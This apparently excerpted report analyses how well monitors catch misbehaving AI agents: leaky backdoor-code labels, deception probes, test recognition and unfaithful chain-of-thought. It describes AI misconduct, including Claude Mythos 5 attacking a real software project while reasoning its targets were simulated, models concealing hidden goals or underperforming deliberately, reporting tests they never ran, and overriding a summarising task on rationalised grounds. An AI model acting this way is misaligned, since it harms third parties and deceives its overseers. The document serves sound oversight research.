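A second classifier used no code, only the problem's difficulty, the length of its statement and its number of test cases. It reached an AUROC of 0.766, again above 20 of the 24 monitors. These features predicted the labels because of how the labels were chosen. The dataset had a backdoor for 892 of the test problems, but 720 of these didn't work, and for those problems the dataset used the human program as an honest example. A backdoor is more likely to work when there are few tests to pass, so the backdoored problems had 21 test cases on average and the honest ones 39. When Debsarkar and Nahata fitted the classifier to problems outside the test set, where a different selection rule had reversed this pattern, its AUROC on the test set was 0.298, far worse than guessing.

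To find out what the word-frequency classifier was responding to, they had Claude Sonnet 5 write new programs of both kinds and substituted them one kind at a time. They refitted the classifier for each combination, and the table gives its AUROC on 99 problems where both the older models and Sonnet 5 had produced a backdoor that counted as working.

| Author of the honest programs | Older models' backdoors | Sonnet 5's backdoors |
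|---|---|---|
| People | 0.789 | 0.953 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.905 | 0.749 |

The classifier did best when Sonnet 5 had written one side and someone else the other, so it was largely recognising authors. When the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both sides of a larger set of 611 problems, most with backdoors that failed, the AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.534, close to chance. When Sonnet 5 wrote both sides of a similar set, the AUROC fell only from 0.865 to 0.750, partly because asking for a flaw also changed how Sonnet 5 laid out its programs. It fell to 0.641 when the honest request used the same wording without the part about the flaw.

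At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest programs, the word-frequency classifier caught 36% of the older models' backdoors in the original pairs, after Debsarkar and Nahata had removed the invalid ones. When Sonnet 5 had written both programs in each pair, the classifier caught only 4%, although its AUROC on the 99 problems was still a respectable 0.749. A recall of 80% on the original pairs would be weaker evidence of a monitor's ability than it seems, because a classifier that can't follow code already catches 36%.

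The study doesn't show that any published monitor uses these shortcuts. Debsarkar and Nahata ran two monitors of their own, both prompted without examples, and authorship had little effect on the one based on Sonnet 5. Its AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.966 when honest programs written by Sonnet 5 replaced the human-written ones. Its decisions on individual pairs were also unrelated to the classifier's. A monitor trained on the dataset would be more likely to learn the shortcuts, and a high score on such data can't rule that out.

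### Backdoors that were not real

In the dataset, a backdoor counted as working if the program's output on the attacker's chosen input differed from an honest program's output. Nobody had checked whether the problem allowed that input. If a problem specifies that the first number is never larger than the second, a strange answer to an input that breaks this rule doesn't show that the backdoor works. Debsarkar and Nahata found that 17 of the 172 backdoored test programs failed only on forbidden inputs. Another 7 gave a wrong answer on a public test, so ordinary testing would catch them. Together, these 24 programs make up about one in seven of the backdoored test programs.

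The same fault affected the new programs. On the 99 problems, the checks rejected 14 of the older models' backdoors and 40 of Sonnet 5's. Before the checks, at a false-positive rate of 2%, the Sonnet 5 monitor caught 77% of the older models' backdoors and 37% of Sonnet 5's, which made the newer model look much better at hiding its attacks. On the 54 problems where both backdoors were real, the monitor caught 78% of the older models' and 61% of Sonnet 5's. Most of the gap had come from counting it as a miss when the monitor correctly didn't flag a program without a real backdoor. The monitor's median suspicion score, out of 100, was 5 for Sonnet 5's rejected backdoors and 68 for its others. About 60% of Sonnet 5's backdoors passed the checks, so the formula for wrong labels gives 60% of 61%, or about 37%, which is nearly the original figure. However, part of the rise from 37% to 61% came from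 dropping problems.

The remaining gap of 17 percentage points is uncertain. It rests on 54 problems and one attacking model, and its 95% interval runs from almost zero to 32 points. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the interval includes zero. The threshold also depends on the two highest-scoring of 99 human programs. With the threshold set on Sonnet 5's honest programs instead, the monitor caught 83% and 74%, so changing only the author of the honest programs raised recall on Sonnet 5's backdoors by 13 points. A team that sets its threshold on a benchmark's honest examples would inherit this error, which it can avoid by using benign traffic from its own agents.

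Invalid labels had little effect on the ranking of monitors. Removing the 24 faulty programs from the standard test changed the published monitors' AUROC by a median of 0.010. Invalid labels distort results more when a team compares attackers or reports absolute recall.

### Why deception is hard to label

Researchers can check a backdoor by running a program, but they have no equivalent check for strategic deception. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome, so whether an example counts as deception depends on what the model believes and wants. They attribute a belief to a model when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and they argue that current test sets rarely contain enough evidence to make that attribution.

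It can be unclear whether the model has a strategy or only a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that developers rewarded for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may only have picked up a way of writing. To find out, a tester would have to vary what the monitor appears to know and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

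Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model meant to deceive. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, in which a secret service agent must answer the President about a possible security breach. Gemini lied, but it wrote the answer as fiction, with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. When they asked Gemini to guess the job of the person who wrote such prompts, it very often said AI safety researcher or AI engineer, answers it rarely gave for prompts from real users. The benchmark would label the reply dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to fool anyone.

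A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make it drop the claim. But it almost always gave up a MASK persona once they told it it could stop role-playing. If Gemini really believes it is Qwen in that conversation, saying so isn't a lie, but a tester who compared the statement with Gemini's usual answer would label it as one.

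These ambiguities matter most for monitors meant to detect lies, hidden goals or deliberate underperformance. They don't affect misbehaviour that is directly visible in the log, such as an uploaded access token.

### Ways around the labelling problem

One option is to label statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. Examples of these are easier to produce than examples of strategic deception. Smith and colleagues point out that the tester still has to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. A detector of such statements would also miss an agent that misleads people with true ones.

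An example is easy to label as deceptive when the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead someone. But if labels rely only on such statements, every positive example contains a written plan, and deception without one is labelled benign. A monitor could reach 100% recall on this set by recognising written plans, even if it missed all other deception.

Smith and colleagues had hoped that model organisms would solve the problem, because the tester chooses the fault. But training mainly shapes what a model does, and may produce only a reflex. Testers can also try to make a model believe a false claim by training it on documents that describe the claim as true. This works with some claims and fails with others, especially implausible ones, so the tester has to check for the belief as they would in any other model. Training the model to hide the belief makes checking harder, because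 the tester can no longer find out by asking whether the training worked. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that also affect behaviour. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman may answer differently even if it refuses to say so.

Agents doing real work offer better evidence, since their actions may contradict what they have said. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such cases, but researchers must also rule out a larger number of innocent explanations, and today's models may not deceive strategically in these settings at all.

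### Whether detectors generalise from staged lies

A detector trained on simple examples can work on hard cases if what it learns carries over. This often happens in machine learning, and Smith and colleagues accept that it may happen for deception. They object that nobody can confirm it without some hard cases that have reliable labels. Studies from 2026 have begun to test this by applying detectors trained on staged lies to lies that nobody had requested.

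The results in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) are fairly encouraging. Luikham trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an older open-weight model. In the spontaneous cases, the prompt gave the model a reason to deceive but did not tell it to, and another model judged whether it had. A probe trained on instructed lies reached an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies.

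That difference could mean a large gap in recall at a strict threshold. If both groups of scores were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.981 would correspond to a recall of 64% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and 0.918 to a recall of 27%. Probes trained on instructed lies to classify the type of deception transferred much worse, correctly identifying only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

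*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which detection almost completely failed to transfer from lies the model was instructed to tell to unprompted ones. The detector had an overall AUROC of 0.94 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 on one with 70 billion, but only 9% of the smaller model's lies and 4% of the larger model's were unprompted. At the threshold in use, it flagged 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of the larger model's. When each lie was compared with a truthful answer to the same question, the detector ranked unprompted lies only slightly better than chance in most versions of the test, while prompted lies stayed near the top of the scale.

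Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the unprompted lies were subtle. The lies relied on omission, euphemism and selective framing, and in several the damaging fact was almost as plain as in the truthful answer, so some of the labels may be doubtful. Still, a team that had seen only the combined AUROC would not have known that recall on unprompted lies was so low.

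The best evidence for generalisation comes from *Telling FIBS*, a later paper by some of the same researchers. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts from 28 families. To address the difficulties that Smith and colleagues raise, they targeted known falsehoods, mostly statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript. They then tested the probes on politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely without being told to lie. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. However, the test left out half-truths. A judge model scored each answer for deception from 0 to 100, and the test included only answers that scored below 10 or above 90. The subtle lies that the earlier detector missed might well have scored in between.

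*Telling FIBS* also includes eight model organisms with hidden goals, which they deny when asked. The same denial can be true of one organism and false of another, so a monitor that reads only the text can't identify the lie. The probes separated true from false denials with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.997 for five organisms and just over 0.80 for two. For the eighth, trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, the AUROC was 0.63. After further tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that this model doesn't necessarily believe, in that context, that it has the goal. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but it also illustrates the labelling problem, since a low score can mean either that the detector missed a lie or that there was no lie to find.

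The paper's tests on agents are further from natural misbehaviour because the agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. To score each step, the researchers asked the agent a question about its conduct and read its activations. In one set of long runs, general questions caused too many false positives, so they asked instead whether the agent had acted towards a hidden side task. That question fits the test's design, but a team looking for natural misbehaviour may not know what to ask about.

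A detector trained on lies that a model was told to tell may partly be detecting the instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the training data did. The probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) responded to deceptive instructions whether or not the model went on to deceive. Such a probe could have excellent recall on prompted cases but very little on natural ones. Current evidence gives a team some confidence that recall on blatant staged lies carries over to blatant unprompted ones, but no good grounds for expecting the same recall on omissions and half-truths.

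### Models that recognise tests

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, leaving the tester with few positives. In April 2026, AISI reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but it couldn't rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. A model may also behave worse in a test if it thinks that nobody can get hurt. The tester then has plenty of positives, but the model may have made less effort to hide its actions, and its reasoning may contain remarks about simulations that a monitor could detect.

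An agent's remarks about being in a test are poor evidence of why it acted. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose developers had no part in the test. AISI examined why in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). According to the Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether an attack would be harmful. The rate of attacks didn't fall in replays where they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

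The model often agreed that an attack would do harm when the researchers asked, but when they let it continue, it tended to reason that the targets were simulated. It never made the opposite mistake of treating simulated targets as real, and AISI describes this pattern as motivated reasoning. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in the original run, the agent had noted that GitHub was probably real but still treated the developers as part of the scenario.

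The replays all come from one incident, and the results differ between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic, in a separate analysis, restarted the run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The conditions were also unusual because, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, such tests run with open internet access and some safety filters off. Still, a team that discarded every case in which the agent says it is in a test would have discarded an attack on real people. A team also can't assume that an agent is right when it says it is in a test. Anthropic found that in four other incidents the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when it was connected to the internet.

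It is better to keep such cases and measure how much the remarks affect the monitor, by deleting the remarks from the reasoning and scoring the trajectories again. If recall drops from 80% to 60%, a quarter of the apparent catches depended on words that may be absent from natural misbehaviour. The comparison should also include benign runs that mention a test, because a monitor that flags any talk of simulations would raise false alarms on them.

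### A checklist for accepting a set of positives

Few sets of staged examples will pass every check below. A set that fails some of them can still expose a weak monitor, since missing even examples with a giveaway is a bad sign. But the team shouldn't quote the monitor's recall on that set as an estimate of its recall on natural misbehaviour.

1. **Origin.** Record who or what produced each case, with which prompt or training, and what evidence supports the label. An instruction to misbehave isn't enough evidence on its own.
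2. **Effect.** Confirm that the misbehaviour took place, by running the code or reading the log. Do this for every case before looking at the monitor's scores, because a team that checks only the misses will remove only those and inflate recall.
3. **Matched benign cases.** Have the same person or model produce benign versions of the same tasks, with the same wording apart from the request to misbehave. If some positives have been through an editor, edit some benign cases too.
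4. **Selection.** Choose the benign cases without regard to whether an attack on the same task succeeded.
5. **Simple classifiers.** Train one classifier on word frequencies, one on length and one on facts about the task, and measure their recall on held-out cases at the false-alarm limit. A classifier with no useful information catches about 0.5% of positives at a limit of 0.5%. If one catches far more, find out what it is using.
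6. **Threshold.** Take it from the deployment's own benign traffic, not from the benign half of the test set.
7. **Meaning of deception.** State whether the label refers to a known falsehood, a written intention or a trained fault, and how the tester ruled out role-play and a changed belief.
8. **Unprompted cases.** Report recall on these separately, with the count, even if there are only five.
9. **Test recognition.** Report recall with and without the agent's remarks about being in a test.

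## Misbehaviour among ordinary unfaithful reasoning

Harmless trajectories with unfaithful reasoning take up more of the audit budget the more common they are and the higher the monitor scores them. Researchers have measured how common unfaithful reasoning is, but mostly on test questions rather than in the traffic of working agents.

### Opposed questions, planted hints and edited prompts

Researchers can't observe a model's real reasons directly, so they look for behaviour that the stated reasons can't explain. One way is to ask a question comparing two things, then ask it again with the two swapped. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, saying that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat lies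 south of the river, it also answered no, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might seem acceptable on its own, but the model can't have been following both.

They put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three criteria:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
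- Across all questions of the same type, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. It was 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are not estimates for the agents in use now.

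They are also shares of question pairs, so a team can't use them as the share of trajectories with unfaithful reasoning. In a pair that only just meets the accuracy criterion, the model might answer one question correctly in all ten responses and the other in five. Only five of the 20 responses are wrong, so 13.49% of pairs could correspond to as few as 3.4% of responses. The true share could also be higher, because the criteria exclude milder inconsistencies. The questions also compare things of similar size or date, where a lean towards yes or no is more likely to decide the answer.

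Some of the pairs met the criteria by chance. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still qualified. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in OpenAI's tests, which compare a model's behaviour with and without a change to the prompt. If the change has no effect, about half of the measured effects will still be positive. Keeping only the large ones favours results inflated by chance, so it overstates the effect. OpenAI now uses 60% of the responses to decide whether a case shows an effect and the other 40% to measure it. A team that searches its own traffic for unfaithful reasoning should split its samples the same way.

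A second method is to plant a hint in the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, a judge model checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate of acknowledgement was 69.7% overall, and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young ran these tests in February and March 2026, and included several of the leading open-weight models of the time.

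The denominator here is the answers that a hint had changed, of which there were 10,276 among 29,880 runs with a written hint. In 3,115 of them the reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint. That is 30% of the changed answers but only 10% of the hinted runs. To get a share of ordinary traffic, a team would need one more factor, the share of tasks that contain such a cue:

share unfaithful = share with a cue × share where the cue changes the result × share unacknowledged

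Given Young's averages, unfaithful reasoning would reach 5% of traffic if about half of all tasks contained a cue as strong as these hints. That figure is plausible because long agent tasks involve many choices, each with its own possible cues, but it is not a measurement.

### Rates that depend on the judge

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 answers and got quite different rates. A list of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. A pipeline that passed the remaining cases to three judge models raised this to 82.6%, while a single Claude Sonnet 4 judge gave the 69.7% above. The table breaks down the pipeline's and the single judge's rates by type of hint.

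| What the hint said about the wrong answer | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes it | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

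The gap is largest when the hint is a professor's opinion. A model may write that the professor favours B, then argue for B on other grounds. The text patterns count this as an acknowledgement because the reasoning mentions the hint. The Sonnet judge often doesn't, because it checks whether the reasoning depends on the hint. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet.

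A team's estimate of the share of unfaithful reasoning could therefore change by a factor of 1.7 (30.3% of changed answers versus 17.4%) with no change in the agents. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that metric-based detection fails on questions the model gets wrong, which is where a team would most want it to work.

A third method, from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), starts from real conversations. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model picks out unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the investigator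 moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, so the show's position affected the choice far more than its fame did.

Karvonen and colleagues give examples of such cases and leave the question of how common they are to later work. Their example shows how ordinary unfaithful reasoning can be. The choice of a cartoon harmed nobody, and an auditor would have wasted ten minutes on that trajectory.

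### Reasoning that looks responsible

A monitor can also put too much trust in reasoning that sounds careful. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair had the same wording and structure, but one made a claim that models generally accept and the other made a conflicting claim. The task was to report what the source said, so a faithful summary would repeat even a false claim, though the model could add a separate disclaimer. "Faithful" here means accurate to the source document, which is different from reasoning that accurately reflects what caused the model's answer.

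Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the conflicting claims faithfully 66.7% of the time when it summarised directly, but only 10.3% when the prompt asked it to reason first. Zahraei and colleagues classified 65.1% of its reasoning as "rationalized override", in which the model argues that the source is misinformation and then declines to report it. On safety and social topics, the figure was 96.7%. A person skimming this reasoning would see a model taking care over accuracy and might not notice that it had stopped doing the task.

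The monitor can detect the problem only by comparing the reasoning and the output with the user's instructions. Comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal it, because the reasoning expresses distrust of the source and the output reflects that distrust. The reasoning from GPT-4o, an older model, tended to discuss the summary's structure and style with no mention of the change to the claim, so only a comparison with the source document would expose that change.

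Whether any of this is misbehaviour depends on the use. Leaving a false health claim out of a newsletter summary may do no harm, but dropping a patient's reported symptom from a clinical note because it seems implausible could hurt someone. The documents were written to provoke a conflict, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary summarising.

Training can change these habits quickly. One version of the open model Tulu-3 70B reversed the source's claim without warning in 6.2% of its summaries on safety topics. After a further stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it did so in 46.9%. Moving agents to a new model version may therefore make their benign traffic differ from the traffic used to set the threshold.

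### Mismatch and harm

A team could set its monitor to raise an alarm whenever the reasoning doesn't match the behaviour, or whenever the behaviour is harmful. Both conditions hold in only one of the four cases below.

| | Reasoning matches behaviour | Reasoning misreports or omits the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | The agent picks the faster library and says so | The agent picks the library a colleague likes but cites only speed |
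| Harmful | The agent says it will use an administrator's password it found, and does | The agent deletes records to hide a failed test and says it is freeing disk space |

A mismatch alarm covers the right-hand column and a harm alarm covers the bottom row. Suppose unfaithful reasoning appears in 5% of the benign trajectories in the running example and in four of the ten bad ones. Even a perfect mismatch detector would flag about 5,000 trajectories a week. The auditors could read a tenth of them and would find one bad trajectory every two or three weeks. The other six bad trajectories would never raise an alarm, because the agent accurately described what it was doing.

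Real mismatch detectors add errors. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker in a simulator and checked whether each took the action it had concluded it should take. When the models wrote their conclusion in an explicit tag, their actions differed from it in 0.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When software had to extract the conclusion from free text, the apparent mismatch rate was 22% to 26%, mostly because of extraction errors.

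Even a 0.7% mismatch rate is high when setting an alarm threshold. If an agent made 40 such decisions in a trajectory and the mismatches were independent, about 24% of trajectories would contain at least one. Wang also found that some errors arose earlier, when a model misapplied a rule it had just stated correctly. For Haiku, 99.5% of these errors were in the cautious direction, which looks more like a habit of playing safe than an attempt to mislead.

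Guan and colleagues make a related argument that reasoning should be judged by what a monitor can infer from it. A model that multiplies two long numbers may not write out that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning then leaves out part of its computation, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. Monitoring therefore doesn't require complete faithfulness, which they consider hard or impossible to measure anyway.

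### Severity rules and audit labels

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) grades harm on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 is behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. Most of what the monitor flags is less severe, such as overstating confidence or claiming more success than the work supports.

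Low-severity flags far outnumber severe ones. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, had GPT-6 Astra redo the last turn of each with simulated tools, and ran its monitor on the results. The monitor assigned level 1 or 2 to 13.62% of the tasks and level 3 to 0.063%, or 34 tasks. At those rates, an organisation with 100,000 trajectories a week would get about 13,600 low-severity flags and 63 severe ones. Its auditors could read every severe flag and still have most of their 500 audits left.

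These are the closest figures for a frontier model of late 2026, but they are counts of a monitor's flags, not of confirmed misbehaviour or unfaithful reasoning. The setting was also artificial, and in 9.6% of the tasks Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test. The monitor gave Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, level 1 or 2 flags on 19.46% of the same tasks and level 3 flags on 0.135%. Astra's rate was 30% lower for level 1 or 2 flags and about half as high for level 3 flags.

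Auditors can separate unfaithful reasoning from harm by recording two labels for each trajectory. They first judge severity from the instructions, actions and results, asking whether the agent went beyond what the user allowed and what damage it did or could have done. Then they record whether the reasoning was accurate, unfaithful or unclear. If they judged the reasoning first, a suspicious explanation could bias their judgement of a harmless action. They use only the severity label to decide whether an alarm was a true positive.

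A false statement to the user belongs under severity, not under the reasoning label. An agent that reports passing tests it never ran has misled someone who may rely on the result, even if its private reasoning was accurate. Deliberate underperformance is an exception to the usual order of judging severity before reading the reasoning, because OpenAI notes that it often can't be distinguished from an honest mistake by actions alone. In these cases the auditor has to read the reasoning first, and should record which sentences the severity judgement depends on.

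If the second label adds two minutes to a ten-minute audit, the 500 weekly audits fall to about 417. Labelling the reasoning in a random 50 alarms takes only as long as ten audits. If 35 of those 50 had unfaithful reasoning, the exact 95% interval would be 55% to 82%, enough to show that such alarms make up most of the queue. The labelling instructions need to state whether a passing mention of a cue counts as an acknowledgement, since Young's two main classifiers agreed on only 56.5% of the cases with a professor's opinion.

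### A worked mixture

A simple numerical example shows how harmless unfaithful reasoning affects the threshold. Suppose the monitor's scores for each kind of trajectory are normally distributed with variance 1. The means, which are invented, are 0 for clean benign trajectories, 1.5 for harmless unfaithful ones, 2.5 for natural misbehaviour and 4 for staged misbehaviour.

A team that calibrates on clean trajectories alone sets the threshold for a 0.5% false-positive rate at 2.58. At that threshold the monitor catches 92% of staged misbehaviour and 47% of natural misbehaviour. It also flags 14% of harmless unfaithful trajectories, which the calibration sample didn't contain. If u is the share of benign traffic with unfaithful reasoning and Q(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution above x, the false-positive rate at threshold t is

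FPR = (1 − u)·Q(t) + u·Q(t − 1.5)

With u at 5% and t at 2.58, the false-alarm rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 14.1%, or about 1.2%. The auditors would receive about 1,180 false alarms a week instead of 500, and 705 of them would come from the unfaithful 5% of traffic. To bring the rate back to 0.5%, the team has to raise the threshold to about 2.97.

| Kind of trajectory | Mean score | Share above 2.58 | Share above 2.97 |
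|---|---|---|---|
| Clean benign | 0 | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Harmless unfaithful | 1.5 | 14% | 7% |
| Natural misbehaviour | 2.5 | 47% | 32% |
| Staged misbehaviour | 4 | 92% | 85% |

Raising the threshold lowers recall by 7 points on staged misbehaviour and by 15 on natural misbehaviour, because more of the natural cases lie close to the threshold. If the team's test set contains only staged cases, the team would see only the 7-point drop. Unfaithful trajectories would still account for about 360 of the 500 false alarms.

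The means are invented, so the next table shows the effect of changing them one at a time, with the threshold set for a 0.5% false-positive rate in each case.

| Assumption changed | FPR at 2.58 | New threshold | Staged recall | Natural recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 2.97 | 85% | 32% |
| 1% of benign traffic is unfaithful | 0.6% | 2.67 | 91% | 43% |
| 20% of benign traffic is unfaithful | 3.2% | 3.48 | 70% | 16% |
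| Unfaithful trajectories have a mean of 2.5 | 2.8% | 3.79 | 58% | 10% |
| Natural misbehaviour has a mean of 3.5 | 1.2% | 2.97 | 85% | 70% |

The gap between staged and natural recall comes from the assumption that their means differ by 1.5. The gap is already 45 points without any unfaithful traffic, and adding the unfaithful 5% widens it only to 53. If natural and staged misbehaviour had the same mean, there would be no gap at any value of u. The unfaithful traffic causes the extra alarms, and both recall figures fall when the team corrects for those alarms.

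In the fourth row, harmless unfaithful trajectories have the same score distribution as natural misbehaviour, so the monitor can't tell them apart. Recall falls to about 10%, the share of the 5,000 unfaithful trajectories that 500 audits can cover.

A team can replace some of these numbers with measurements. It can estimate the mean for unfaithful trajectories by planting harmless cues in its own agents' tasks, selecting the runs where a cue changed the choice but the reasoning didn't mention it, and scoring those runs with the monitor. Planted cues may be more obvious than those in real work, so the result is approximate. The mean for natural misbehaviour is harder to measure because it requires natural cases. It may also change with each new model, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra's less revealing reasoning.

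### If natural misbehaviour is easier to catch

Natural misbehaviour may look more suspicious than staged misbehaviour, contrary to the model's assumption. Testers often tell an agent to hide what it is doing. An agent that oversteps to finish its task has no such instruction and may describe its plan openly.

Some of the evidence on hints supports this. In Young's tests, models acknowledged hints that involved gaming a grader or using a stolen answer key in nearly 80% of cases, compared with 54% for hints that gave a professor's opinion and 36% for hints that gave an answer the model had supposedly chosen earlier. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents behave the same way, much of the unfaithful reasoning in ordinary traffic will conceal harmless influences, while agents that break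 rules will often state their reasoning openly.

If we swap the two means in the worked example, so that natural misbehaviour has a mean of 4 and staged concealment 2.5, their recall swaps too. At the threshold of 2.97, a team would measure 32% recall on its staged cases, while the monitor would catch 85% of the natural ones. The team might then replace a good monitor or hire auditors it doesn't need.

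A mixture of open and concealed cases is more likely than either extreme. If 80% of natural misbehaviour were openly stated and scored around 4, and the rest scored around 2.5, overall recall would be 74%. A team that had tested only on blatant staged cases would have expected 85%, and one that had tested only on concealed cases, 32%. Reporting recall separately for staged cases with open reasoning and those with concealed reasoning gives a range that would contain the true figure in this example.

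There are reasons not to count on models being open about misbehaviour. Young's hints were explicit, and the one about the answer key told the model to use the information, so the model may have treated acknowledging it as part of following instructions. Young also cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward but mentioned them in under 2% of cases. Models may therefore be much less open about natural misbehaviour that training has rewarded than about misbehaviour that arises in the middle of a task.

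It also matters which text the monitor reads. A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero. A monitor that sees only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgements. An open statement also helps only if the monitor recognises it as a problem. An agent that writes "the normal route is blocked, so I'll use the admin connection" sounds competent, and a monitor that looks for signs of deceit may give it a low score.

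### What each remedy costs

Calibrating on a random sample of real traffic, using the rule for setting a threshold from ordinary scores, corrects the false-positive rate. Nobody has to identify the unfaithful trajectories, because the sample contains them in their usual proportion however faithfulness is defined. In the worked example, this correction lowers natural recall from 47% to 32%.

The organisation could instead keep the threshold at 2.58 and pay for about 680 more audits a week. At ten minutes each, these would take 113 hours and more than double the auditors' workload. If all ten bad trajectories were natural, the extra audits would cover 1.5 more alarms on real cases a week, or one for about every 450 audits. The first 500 audits cover about 3.2 such alarms, or one for about every 156 audits.

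Another option is to prompt the monitor to score harm separately, based on what the agent did and whether the user allowed it, regardless of whether the explanation is convincing. If this lowered the mean score for harmless unfaithful trajectories from 1.5 to 0.5, the threshold for a 0.5% false-positive rate would drop to 2.62 and natural recall would rise to 45%, almost as high as with no unfaithful traffic.

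This works only if the new prompt doesn't discard useful evidence. Odd explanations may contribute to natural misbehaviour's mean score of 2.5. If ignoring them lowered that mean by more than about 0.34, recall on natural cases would fall below the team's previous 32%. The team should therefore compare both prompts on whatever natural cases it has, each with its own threshold. Keeping both prompts would roughly double the cost of that stage of monitoring, and the two scores would have to share one false-alarm limit.

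Evidence from outside the reasoning, such as network logs, file changes and permission records, can help more because it doesn't depend on how the agent explains itself. Suppose a score based on these records has a mean of 0 for both kinds of benign trajectory and 1.5 for natural misbehaviour, again with variance 1, and its errors are independent of the monitor's. If the team adds the two scores and sets a new threshold at 0.5%, recall on natural misbehaviour rises from 32% to 53%.

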